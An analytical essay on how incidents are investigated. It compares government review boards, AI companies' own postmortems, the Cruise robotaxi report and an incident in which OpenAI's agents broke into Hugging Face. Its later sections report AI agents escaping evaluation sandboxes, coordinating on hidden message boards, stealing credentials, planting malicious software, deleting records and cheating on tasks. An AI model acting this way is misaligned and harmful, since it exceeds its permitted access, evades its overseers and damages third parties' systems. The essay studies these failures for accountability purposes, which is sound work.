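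The omission also left a Microsoft decision unexamined. On the day of Smith's testimony, ProPublica reported that Microsoft, fearing it would lose government business, had dismissed an employee's years of warnings about a flaw that the Russian hackers later used. Microsoft did not dispute the employee's account. If the account is right, it explains the pressure behind a decision more fully than anything in the Board's report. Wyden thought that real oversight might have prevented the 2023 intrusion. DHS replied that the two incidents were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have exposed the later problems. It is hard to know whether a review would have prevented the intrusion, but it would at least have brought Microsoft's handling of security warnings to public attention earlier.

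Republicans also objected. In a letter described in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025), Representative Andrew Garbarino wrote that part-time members with jobs in the industry could not be truly independent. He opposed giving the Board subpoena power while these conflicts of interest remained. He also complained that it published no criteria for choosing members or cases. His point about criteria seems right, and publishing them would also have made it harder for DHS to pass over SolarWinds.

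### The dismissal of the Board

In January 2025, days after President Trump's inauguration, DHS dismissed all members of its advisory committees, including the Board's. The memo ordering this, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025), cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The order covered every committee, so it is not evidence of retaliation for the Microsoft report.

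The Board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. One dismissed member told Axios that the review was at an early stage (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). A former member expected that any replacements would have to start from scratch.

A memo could end the inquiry because Congress had never established the Board in law. The Atlantic Council's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) had argued a year earlier that such a body needed protection from changes of government. It recommended that the Board have some full-time members and that lawmakers consider making it an independent agency, as they had done with the NTSB.

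The administration kept the order that created the Board but had not appointed new members when Lawfare reviewed its history. Four Democratic senators asked DHS to re-establish it in May 2025. That September, CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)* page still listed nothing newer than the Microsoft report. The Board now seems to exist only on paper. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties proposed a new review board for cyber and AI incidents in November 2026.

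## Postmortems that AI companies wrote about themselves

Microsoft corrected its postmortem after a government board had asked about it for months. No such board questioned the AI companies that wrote the accounts below, so each company decided for itself what to investigate and publish.

The accounts come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, and cover six well-known episodes in 2025 and 2026. These episodes can illustrate what companies include in such reports and what they leave out, but not how often they do either.

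### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called it "relatively thin". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, was much fuller, and Willison compared it to a good postmortem of an outage.

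OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together reduced the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the model did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert staff who tried it by hand thought it felt "slightly off". None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although its guidelines for model behavior discouraged it and the company had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI said it had to choose between withholding the update because of the testers' concerns and launching it because of the other results. It chose to launch,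 a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's postmortem is the best evidence in the group that a company can report on its own decisions. OpenAI identified a decision, an earlier warning and its reason for overriding the warning. It also found a weakness in its oversight. Some safety tests could block a launch, but its review of general behavior was "less robust and formalized". The main remedy was organizational. OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior or personality could now block a launch, even when testers' judgment was the only evidence. The NTSB, which had subpoena power, was no more specific about who at Uber had removed the second operator than OpenAI was about its own decision.

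OpenAI still did not say who made the decision. "We" could mean a product manager, a committee or the chief executive. The company also did not say whether the testers could object to the launch after giving their impressions, or whether anyone outside the product team could have stopped it.

OpenAI's postmortem also didn't mention a deadline. It presented the choice as launching or withholding the update, but OpenAI could presumably have spent another week finding out what was bothering the testers. There may have been no deadline. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so perhaps nobody thought a delay was worth considering. If managers misjudged the evidence, giving more weight to testers may be enough, but if they were short of time, the next group of testers could face the same problem unless someone has the authority to move the date.

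### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), which Anthropic published on September 17, traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

1. From August 5, Anthropic's systems sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the figure to 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31.
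2. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers in English.
3. Engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the fault it was for. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip.

McAllister also explained why Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs. Its evaluations were not sensitive enough, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that would have helped them. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous checks on its live systems and better debugging tools.

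All of this is technical, and the only pressure McAllister mentioned was one he denied: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, records much the same denial on September 9, while the company was still investigating. A company can know its own policy before it has found every bug, so the early denial isn't suspicious in itself. But it addresses only whether Anthropic made Claude worse on purpose.

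An outside investigator might have asked whether demand had overstretched the engineers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a LinkedIn post by Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, who said the company had already experienced "capacity and reliability problems" for much of July and August. There is no evidence that those problems contributed to the bugs.

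The most obvious management decision that may have contributed to the bugs is Anthropic's use of three kinds of chip, each of which needs its own adjustments. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether this flexibility was worth the harm to development speed and customers. McAllister described the arrangement but did not ask whether it was a cause. This omission seems fairly minor, because the bugs were technical faults, the harm was limited, and nothing suggests that managers had overruled a warning.

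### xAI's statements on Grok

On May 14, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made at about 3:15 that morning to Grok's prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

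xAI did not identify the person responsible, even by job title, or explain how one person could bypass the review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it also didn't mention what had happened to the staff involved. The explanation was not new. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February. By May, the more important question was why the company had not closed the gap after the first incident.

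xAI's remedies were better than its explanation. The company promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and Newsday reported that the company would publish Grok's prompts on the software site GitHub. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders inspect some of the company's decisions.

On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the root cause was an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot. xAI said the update had been active for 16 hours and was independent of the language model behind Grok. It then removed the outdated code and reworked the system, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

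In a July 12 post reproduced by Maginative, however, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be correct if the update triggered a tendency the model already had, but xAI's apology mentioned only the update.

xAI was also about to launch a new model, Grok 4, and on July 4 Musk had announced a significant improvement to Grok. The timing makes schedule pressure plausible, but there is no direct evidence of it, and xAI did not discuss it.

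Some legislators asked xAI the organizational questions. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, they asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place, and whether the faulty updates had gone through its normal process. xAI's statements were short posts written within days of each incident, so it would be unfair to expect as much from them as from OpenAI's report, but answering these two questions did not require a long investigation.

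### Anthropic's changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers three changes to Claude Code, a tool for programmers. It resembles OpenAI's report more than Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem.

On March 4, Anthropic reduced the tool's default level of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The lower setting also helped users stay within their usage limits. Users soon complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to see and change, but most people left it on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7 and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

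The second change had a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's record of its earlier reasoning. The third was an instruction to keep answers short, which Anthropic released with a new model, Opus 4.7, on April 16. Weeks of testing had found no problem with the instruction. After users complained, broader tests showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

InfoQ (2026) pointed out that the company's own use of the tool hadn't caught any of the three problems. Anthropic promised to have more employees use the same version as the public, and to release risky changes gradually. It explained its decision about the default in some detail, but didn't say who had made it. It also didn't discuss whether the launch of Opus 4.7 had limited the testing, though several weeks of tests make a last-minute rush unlikely.

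### Anthropic's models on the open internet

The most serious of these episodes, at Anthropic, began on July 21, 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. In one case, Claude stole credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. An outside contractor, Irregular, built the test environments.

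Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and to a "misconfiguration". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the first explanation. Anthropic did not say what each company had believed or which was responsible for checking the connection. It listed precautions that could have helped, such as testing for internet access beforehand and monitoring the runs live, but did not explain why neither company had taken them.

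Anthropic cited "a blameless postmortem culture" and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This was generous to Irregular but made it harder to see who was responsible for what.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) revealed much more about the organization. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and had paused most new features. The company admitted that this effort had overlooked its evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defense.

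Anthropic also reported that by spring 2026 it was producing practice tasks for training its models "faster than our systems could vet them". Some tasks rewarded cheating, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings. In April the company froze changes to the tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10 percent of them for repair. It suspected that the remaining flaws had contributed to the models' behavior in the July incidents.

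That is the closest any of these companies came to naming production pressure as a cause. Anthropic did not explain why it was producing tasks so quickly or who had set the pace. It warned of a "race-to-the-bottom" across the industry but did not connect that danger to any of its own release dates.

Anthropic had also accidentally trained models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its real reasoning. It traced this to several wrong settings and, while investigating, found other problems caused by messy code that had built up over time. Redwood Research, an outside group, drew the organizational conclusion in the title of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood also praised Anthropic for reporting the errors, since it could hardly have made the criticism without those reports.

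### How Anthropic revised its account

In a later assessment, Anthropic corrected its July report. Its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It had also called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (one in which the model's own conduct is at fault), because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

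In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that its newest model stopped its attack after realizing the target was real. But when researchers re-ran the model from points in the same episode, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck. The assessment also says one model had deleted records, which the July report did not mention.

The original errors made the models look better than they were. Anthropic attributed them to its desire to disclose the incidents quickly, which is plausible, since it published within a week of starting its review. It also corrected the errors in much more detail than Microsoft had corrected its account of the stolen key.

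Outside scrutiny may have helped before it formally began, because Anthropic found the missing set of transcripts while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, and the agreement let Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.

### Who acts in the sentence

The companies' wording for the main step in each episode shows how far they connected it with a human decision.

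| Episode | Company's wording | Who acts | Pressure mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | "we decided to launch the model" | OpenAI as a whole | None |
| Claude's 2025 bugs | "three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's response quality" | The bugs | High demand, which Anthropic denied was a cause |
| Grok, May 2025 | "an unauthorized modification was made" | Nobody | None |
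| Grok, July 2025 | "an update to an upstream code path for @grok was implemented" | Nobody | None |
| Claude Code | "we changed Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium" | Anthropic as a whole | Slow responses and usage limits |
| Claude's hacking tests | "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" | Nobody | None in July; the pace of producing training tasks in August |

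The wording is only a rough guide. A company can write "we" throughout and describe only a programming mistake, and some of these episodes may not have involved an important management decision. Still, "we decided" makes clear that someone made a choice, so a reader can ask who, whereas "was implemented" could describe a deliberate choice or an accident.

### What companies do well

Companies can publish quickly. OpenAI published its fuller account a week after it finished releasing the update, while the NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash. When hundreds of millions of people use a product, an early but incomplete explanation may be more useful than a full one two years later.

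Companies also have technical knowledge that outsiders would struggle to match. For its later assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. It also re-ran its models with altered evidence to see whether they would behave differently, and examined the models' internal activity. To do the same, an outside investigator would need access to the models and probably a lot of help from the people who built them.

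The companies present these reports as voluntary candor. OpenAI said it wanted people to understand how it updates ChatGPT and what drives its decisions. In its 2025 postmortem, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it did not usually share so much technical detail. In 2026, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and urged other companies to review their own tests. Its own disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that one company's openness can encourage another's.

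A legal duty to report could weaken this habit if companies expected every admission to bring a fine or a lawsuit. None of these episodes shows whether this would happen. The risk is a better reason to avoid punishing candor than to avoid requiring reports, because a law can protect the reports it requires. For example, US law bars the use of NTSB reports in civil suits.

### Why gaps are likely

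A company's own postmortem has no such protection. In a US civil suit, the other side can generally use a company's published statements as evidence against it. However, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of later safety measures to prove negligence. Describing fixes therefore carries less legal risk than explaining why a manager overruled a warning. These reports do tend to be more detailed about fixes than about managers, though engineers might well write them that way without legal advice.

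Securities law probably has a similar effect. Investors can sue a company for misleading them, but they generally have a weaker case when the company stayed silent. If OpenAI had written that no deadline affected the launch, it would have had to be sure this was true, whereas it took little risk by not mentioning deadlines.

Concern for its reputation may also explain why OpenAI openly admitted a wrong decision but said nothing about the circumstances in which it was made. Most people will forgive a company that misread some test results and says so. They would be less forgiving if managers had ignored testers to beat a competitor, especially at a company that asks the public to trust its judgment about safety.

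McAllister works for Anthropic, and OpenAI's report lists only the company as its author. Employees who write these accounts depend on senior managers for information and for their careers, and those managers can presumably change a draft before publication.

Companies also choose which incidents to report. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) credits OpenAI and Anthropic for their disclosures but argues that a system that relies on voluntary transparency is not a safety system. Anthropic's hacking tests support this argument. When the company published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

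## The law firm's report on the Cruise robotaxi accident

A company can also hire outsiders to investigate it and then publish what they find. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), did this after one of its driverless cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator and published on January 25, 2024. Quinn Emanuel named executives and quoted their messages, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in their postmortems. But the firm's job was to find out what Cruise had told regulators, and it wrote very little about the safety of the cars.

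### The accident

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman entered a crosswalk against the signal. She walked across the lane of an approaching Cruise car and paused in the next lane, where a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car, which had nobody inside, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Almost at once it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

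Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, explained the car's behavior in a technical annex to the report. It concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on afterward. Just before the impact, the car's lidar detected only her raised leg, so the software wrongly located her at the side of the car. The car was programmed to pull over after a side collision instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

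### What Cruise left out

Cruise's first press statement, at 12:53 a.m., did not mention the dragging because its writers did not know about it. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues in the company's crisis channel. By 6:45 a.m. the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and other senior leaders were discussing whether to correct the statement, and they decided not to. According to one employee's message, they were leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

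Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting" the woman. The head of communications wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Forbes reported the dragging on October 6, after hearing about it from a local politician.

Cruise staff planned to play regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then wait for questions. But the employee playing it had a poor internet connection during meetings with the federal regulator, NHTSA, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. NHTSA did not see the whole video clearly, and the DMV's officials said the footage they saw ended before the dragging. Nobody from Cruise told either regulator about the dragging, although a company lawyer preparing for the NHTSA meeting had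 called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly".

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon, but the DMV did not get a copy until October 13. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA, which asks for "post-crash details" on its form. Cruise's failure to explain the dragging mattered less when the video played without interruptions. City officials who saw it that way that afternoon asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it had.

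### Hiring the investigators

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. Cruise paid for the inquiry, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024), and GM was also a client. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including e-mails, texts and Slack messages. It reported having unlimited access to Cruise's staff and records. Such access is an advantage of a commissioned inquiry, because few outsiders could have reconstructed the morning of October 3 almost minute by minute.

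The firm could not compel anyone to talk, and it did not interview the regulators. Its account of the disputed DMV meeting therefore relies mainly on Cruise's employees and documents. Cruise's security analysts examined the computer that had played the video and could not establish which version the DMV saw.

The inquiry also lost witnesses when Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. Only afterward did Quinn Emanuel learn about two remote operators who had been monitoring the car. In Cruise's notes from October, one described the woman landing on the hood and said "You could see and hear the bumps". The other said the car was already pulling over. One declined to speak to the firm and the other did not reply. An investigator with subpoena power could have ordered both to testify. Fortune (2024) noted that the inquiry never established what the remote team had seen. This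 matters because an early report from the operators might have reached executives before the first press statement.

### What the law firm blamed

Quinn Emanuel attributed Cruise's failings to poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public.

The evidence for poor coordination is especially strong. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the meetings with regulators, yet the chief legal officer said he attended the DMV meeting without knowing about it. The paralegal who wrote the first report to NHTSA also said he did not know about the dragging. Cruise's rules let him file the second report without review if he thought nothing had changed, and he did so without review. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, disbanded the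 crisis team less than 24 hours after the accident.

The firm also documented Cruise's hostility toward regulators. Before one call with NHTSA, staff prepared to complain that the agency's planned investigation was "punitive" and bad for the company's reputation. On the night of the accident, an executive had described Cruise as "under siege" from the media. Some frustration was understandable, because early reports had wrongly blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. But Cruise's leaders seem to have been so intent on correcting that mistake that they neglected everything else.

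Quinn Emanuel was more lenient about intent, finding that the evidence did not establish that employees had deliberately tried to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA and showed it to city officials on the same day, which would make little sense if Cruise had planned to hide the dragging from the DMV. This is fairly convincing about what Cruise planned before the DMV meeting, but less so about what it did afterward. One interviewee recalled hearing that a colleague at the meeting had said "we dodged a bullet" because the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Nobody then called the DMV to explain, which was also a choice if employees realized the DMV had missed it.

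The case that Cruise intended to mislead is stronger for its statements to the press. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) credits the law firm with "compelling details" about how Cruise misled the public, but thinks the firm held back in its conclusion. In his view, the deception became intentional at some point. That seems right, since senior communications staff knew the car had moved again while their team was still telling reporters that it had stopped.

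Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the report, thought the conduct it condemned was normal in the technology industry and probably more open than what happens at most large companies. If so, many technology companies would look bad to an outsider who read their messages from the day after an accident.

### What was outside the scope

Cruise asked Quinn Emanuel to examine the company's dealings with regulators and other officials. The firm also looked at statements to the press, apparently on its own initiative. It excluded the safety of Cruise's cars and operations, which it thought engineers were better qualified to judge. But Exponent's engineers, who explained what the software did, excluded Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology" from their own review. Neither firm had the job of asking why managers had allowed cars with this software on the road, the kind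 of question the NTSB had asked about Uber after the Tempe crash.

Exponent found that when the software chose how to respond to a collision, it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. Cruise had therefore designed a car that could hit a pedestrian on one side and then drive on to find a place to pull over. Somebody approved that rule, presumably to keep stopped cars from blocking traffic, and an investigation of organizational causes could start with that decision. Exponent reviewed Cruise's justification for where its cars could pull over, but Cruise blacked out the details in the public version. Smith objected to such redactions, which cover even the number of views the car's cameras can capture.

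Quinn Emanuel did mention Cruise's plans to expand, but only as background to the dispute over disclosure:

- It noted that the bad press arrived when Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco.
- The DMV's director was already due at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss a larger fleet there.
- On October 16, a DMV official hinted that the agency wanted to settle questions about the accident before moving on to Cruise's "ramp up plan".
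- A week later, an executive asked a political consultant why the DMV had gone quiet about the expansion, and learned that it might revoke Cruise's permit.

The firm did not say what the company's growth targets were, who had set them, or whether they had affected decisions about safety. It also did not explore the history of the expansion in its findings. KQED reported that California's Public Utilities Commission had authorized Cruise's driverless service in August 2023. San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). InsideEVs reported that the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck.

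The report devotes only one paragraph to the most important safety decision it describes. Shortly after noon on October 3, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a quick fix. Vogt and West decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case".

They had some grounds for this, since Cruise counted the accident as the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. But the same fault could have made another car drive on with someone underneath. Cruise kept its driverless cars on San Francisco's streets for three more weeks, until the DMV stopped it. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems to correct the fault, and said the new software would have kept the car still on October 2.

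The discussion about grounding the fleet took place less than two hours after the DMV's director was due to talk about enlarging it. An investigator interested in organizational causes would have asked Vogt and West whether the expansion influenced them, though the timing doesn't prove that it did. Quinn Emanuel did not mention the decision about grounding in its conclusions. Its six groups of recommendations concern leadership, training, crisis management and relations with regulators, and none is about when Cruise should ground its cars or enlarge the fleet.

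### What the authorities added

The California DMV acted fastest. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended the permit for Cruise's commercial service on the grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A second order suspended driverless testing. The DMV did not explain how Cruise came to release an unsafe car, but it refused to restore the permits until the company had met the DMV's requirements.

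In NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order*, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. It had also found four earlier reports that needed more detail, which suggests that the omissions in October were not entirely due to one morning's confusion. The order required Cruise to report every 90 days on the benchmarks it used to decide whether to maintain, expand or reduce its operations. This requirement comes closest to addressing the question that Quinn Emanuel left out, but it covered only future decisions, and NHTSA did not examine the benchmarks Cruise had used before the accident.

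Federal prosecutors reached a harsher conclusion than the law firm. They charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes a deferred prosecution agreement in which Cruise admitted responsibility, agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and promised a safety compliance program. Prosecutors can pursue the charge if Cruise breaks its promises within three years.

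That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, even though the charge covers intent to "influence" an investigation as well as deliberate deception, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. The prosecutors didn't identify in their announcement whose intent they meant. A lawyer who suggested changes to the paralegal's draft had attended that morning's meeting with NHTSA, but the prosecutors charged only the company.

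The Public Utilities Commission settled its own case for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The authorities established legal responsibility and imposed conditions, but none of these actions produced a fuller public account of Cruise's management than the law firm's report. What the public knows about events inside the company still comes largely from investigators whom Cruise hired.

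### Why Cruise published

Inquiries that a company commissions from a law firm usually begin in private, because attorney-client privilege lets the company keep the firm's advice confidential. The company can therefore read the findings before deciding whether to release them. Quinn Emanuel briefed the boards of Cruise and GM during its review and gave them the final report before its release.

On January 12, a judge at the Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to file the report by the end of the month, so it might well have become public even if Cruise had not published it. Cruise's covering letter presented publication as a decision its board had made "in full transparency". Cruise did go further than it had to by waiving privilege over its in-house lawyers' communications about the accident in the month after it happened, though not over communications with GM or outside law firms.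 This was more open than Microsoft was when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about Microsoft's inaccurate post.

Cruise also needed its permits back. Welch reported that GM hoped admitting to poor leadership would help return the cars to the road. Among other things, the DMV had demanded an analysis of the accident's root cause and an explanation of why Cruise had not initially shared complete data. Exponent addressed the first demand and Quinn Emanuel the second. This match suggests that regulators can influence the scope of a company's own inquiry by setting questions it must answer to regain its permits. If the DMV had asked how growth targets affected safety decisions, Cruise would have had a strong reason to have someone investigate that too.

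The new managers had little reason to protect their predecessors. Vogt resigned in November, according to SFist (2024), and much of the senior team left in December. By the time Cruise published the report, 11 employees involved in briefing regulators had left. Blaming "poor leadership" therefore did little harm to the remaining managers and made the company look as if it had already dealt with the problem. Prosecutors later gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings and for no longer employing the people responsible. According to Smart Cities Dive, Cruise disclosed investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission on the day it released the report, so it probably had such credit in mind.

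GM was in a different position, because it still owned Cruise. Smith pointed out that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The firm said that Cruise largely operated independently, but it also found that Cruise first mentioned the dragging in a written report to NHTSA "at the urging of GM". That episode reflects well on GM. An inquiry into the growth targets might have been less comfortable for GM, because investigators would have had to ask what it expected from its investment.

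## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders study its AI agents in detail, but not the people who were running them. Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise had roughly the opposite scope, examining the company's executives but not the safety of its cars.

During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. The two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

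### The break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an AI model can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no permitted way to reach the internet or contact the other agents. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident came from that group. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found that Artifactory, a service that supplied software to the sandboxes, also let them leave messages for one another and reach the internet.

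About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Between July 11 and 13, they got into Hugging Face's systems using login credentials exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, played a smaller part.

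The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks. According to METR, most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scoring program, because they expected it to check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several times before the attack. The dates are scattered through the technical report, mostly among descriptions of what the agents did.

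| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known route |
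| July 7 | The rebuilt service was working | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory credentials | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI wrote that on July 5, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But responders had identified one on June 27, and another team had seen one in May. The people deciding whether evaluations could safely resume lacked information that their colleagues had. Boeing had a similar problem when its chief project engineer approved a more powerful MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor.

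The leaders therefore treated the compromise as a software flaw to fix. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the messages only as a side effect. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8 and had a new message board later that day. The Columbia board had warned against stopping at a technical fix.

Stopping the run on June 27 would not by itself have prevented the attack, which came from agents that OpenAI launched from July 7 onward. Acting on the May sighting might have mattered more, because the research model that led the attack was still in training when agents had the earlier message board. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorized communication rose sharply during one of the model's training runs, and that training had reinforced this behavior.

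The May sighting was probably less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI says models often find unintended shortcuts during training, and an agent leaving a note in a software store may have looked like another one. A fair judgment depends on how many similar oddities the team was seeing, which OpenAI did not report. The June 27 advice is harder to excuse, because by then responders had connected the message board with a security alert.

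OpenAI also played no known part in ending the attack. Many of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20.

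### How OpenAI described the decisions

In the technical report, OpenAI said it was focusing on "technical lessons" and was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and evaluation. It conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

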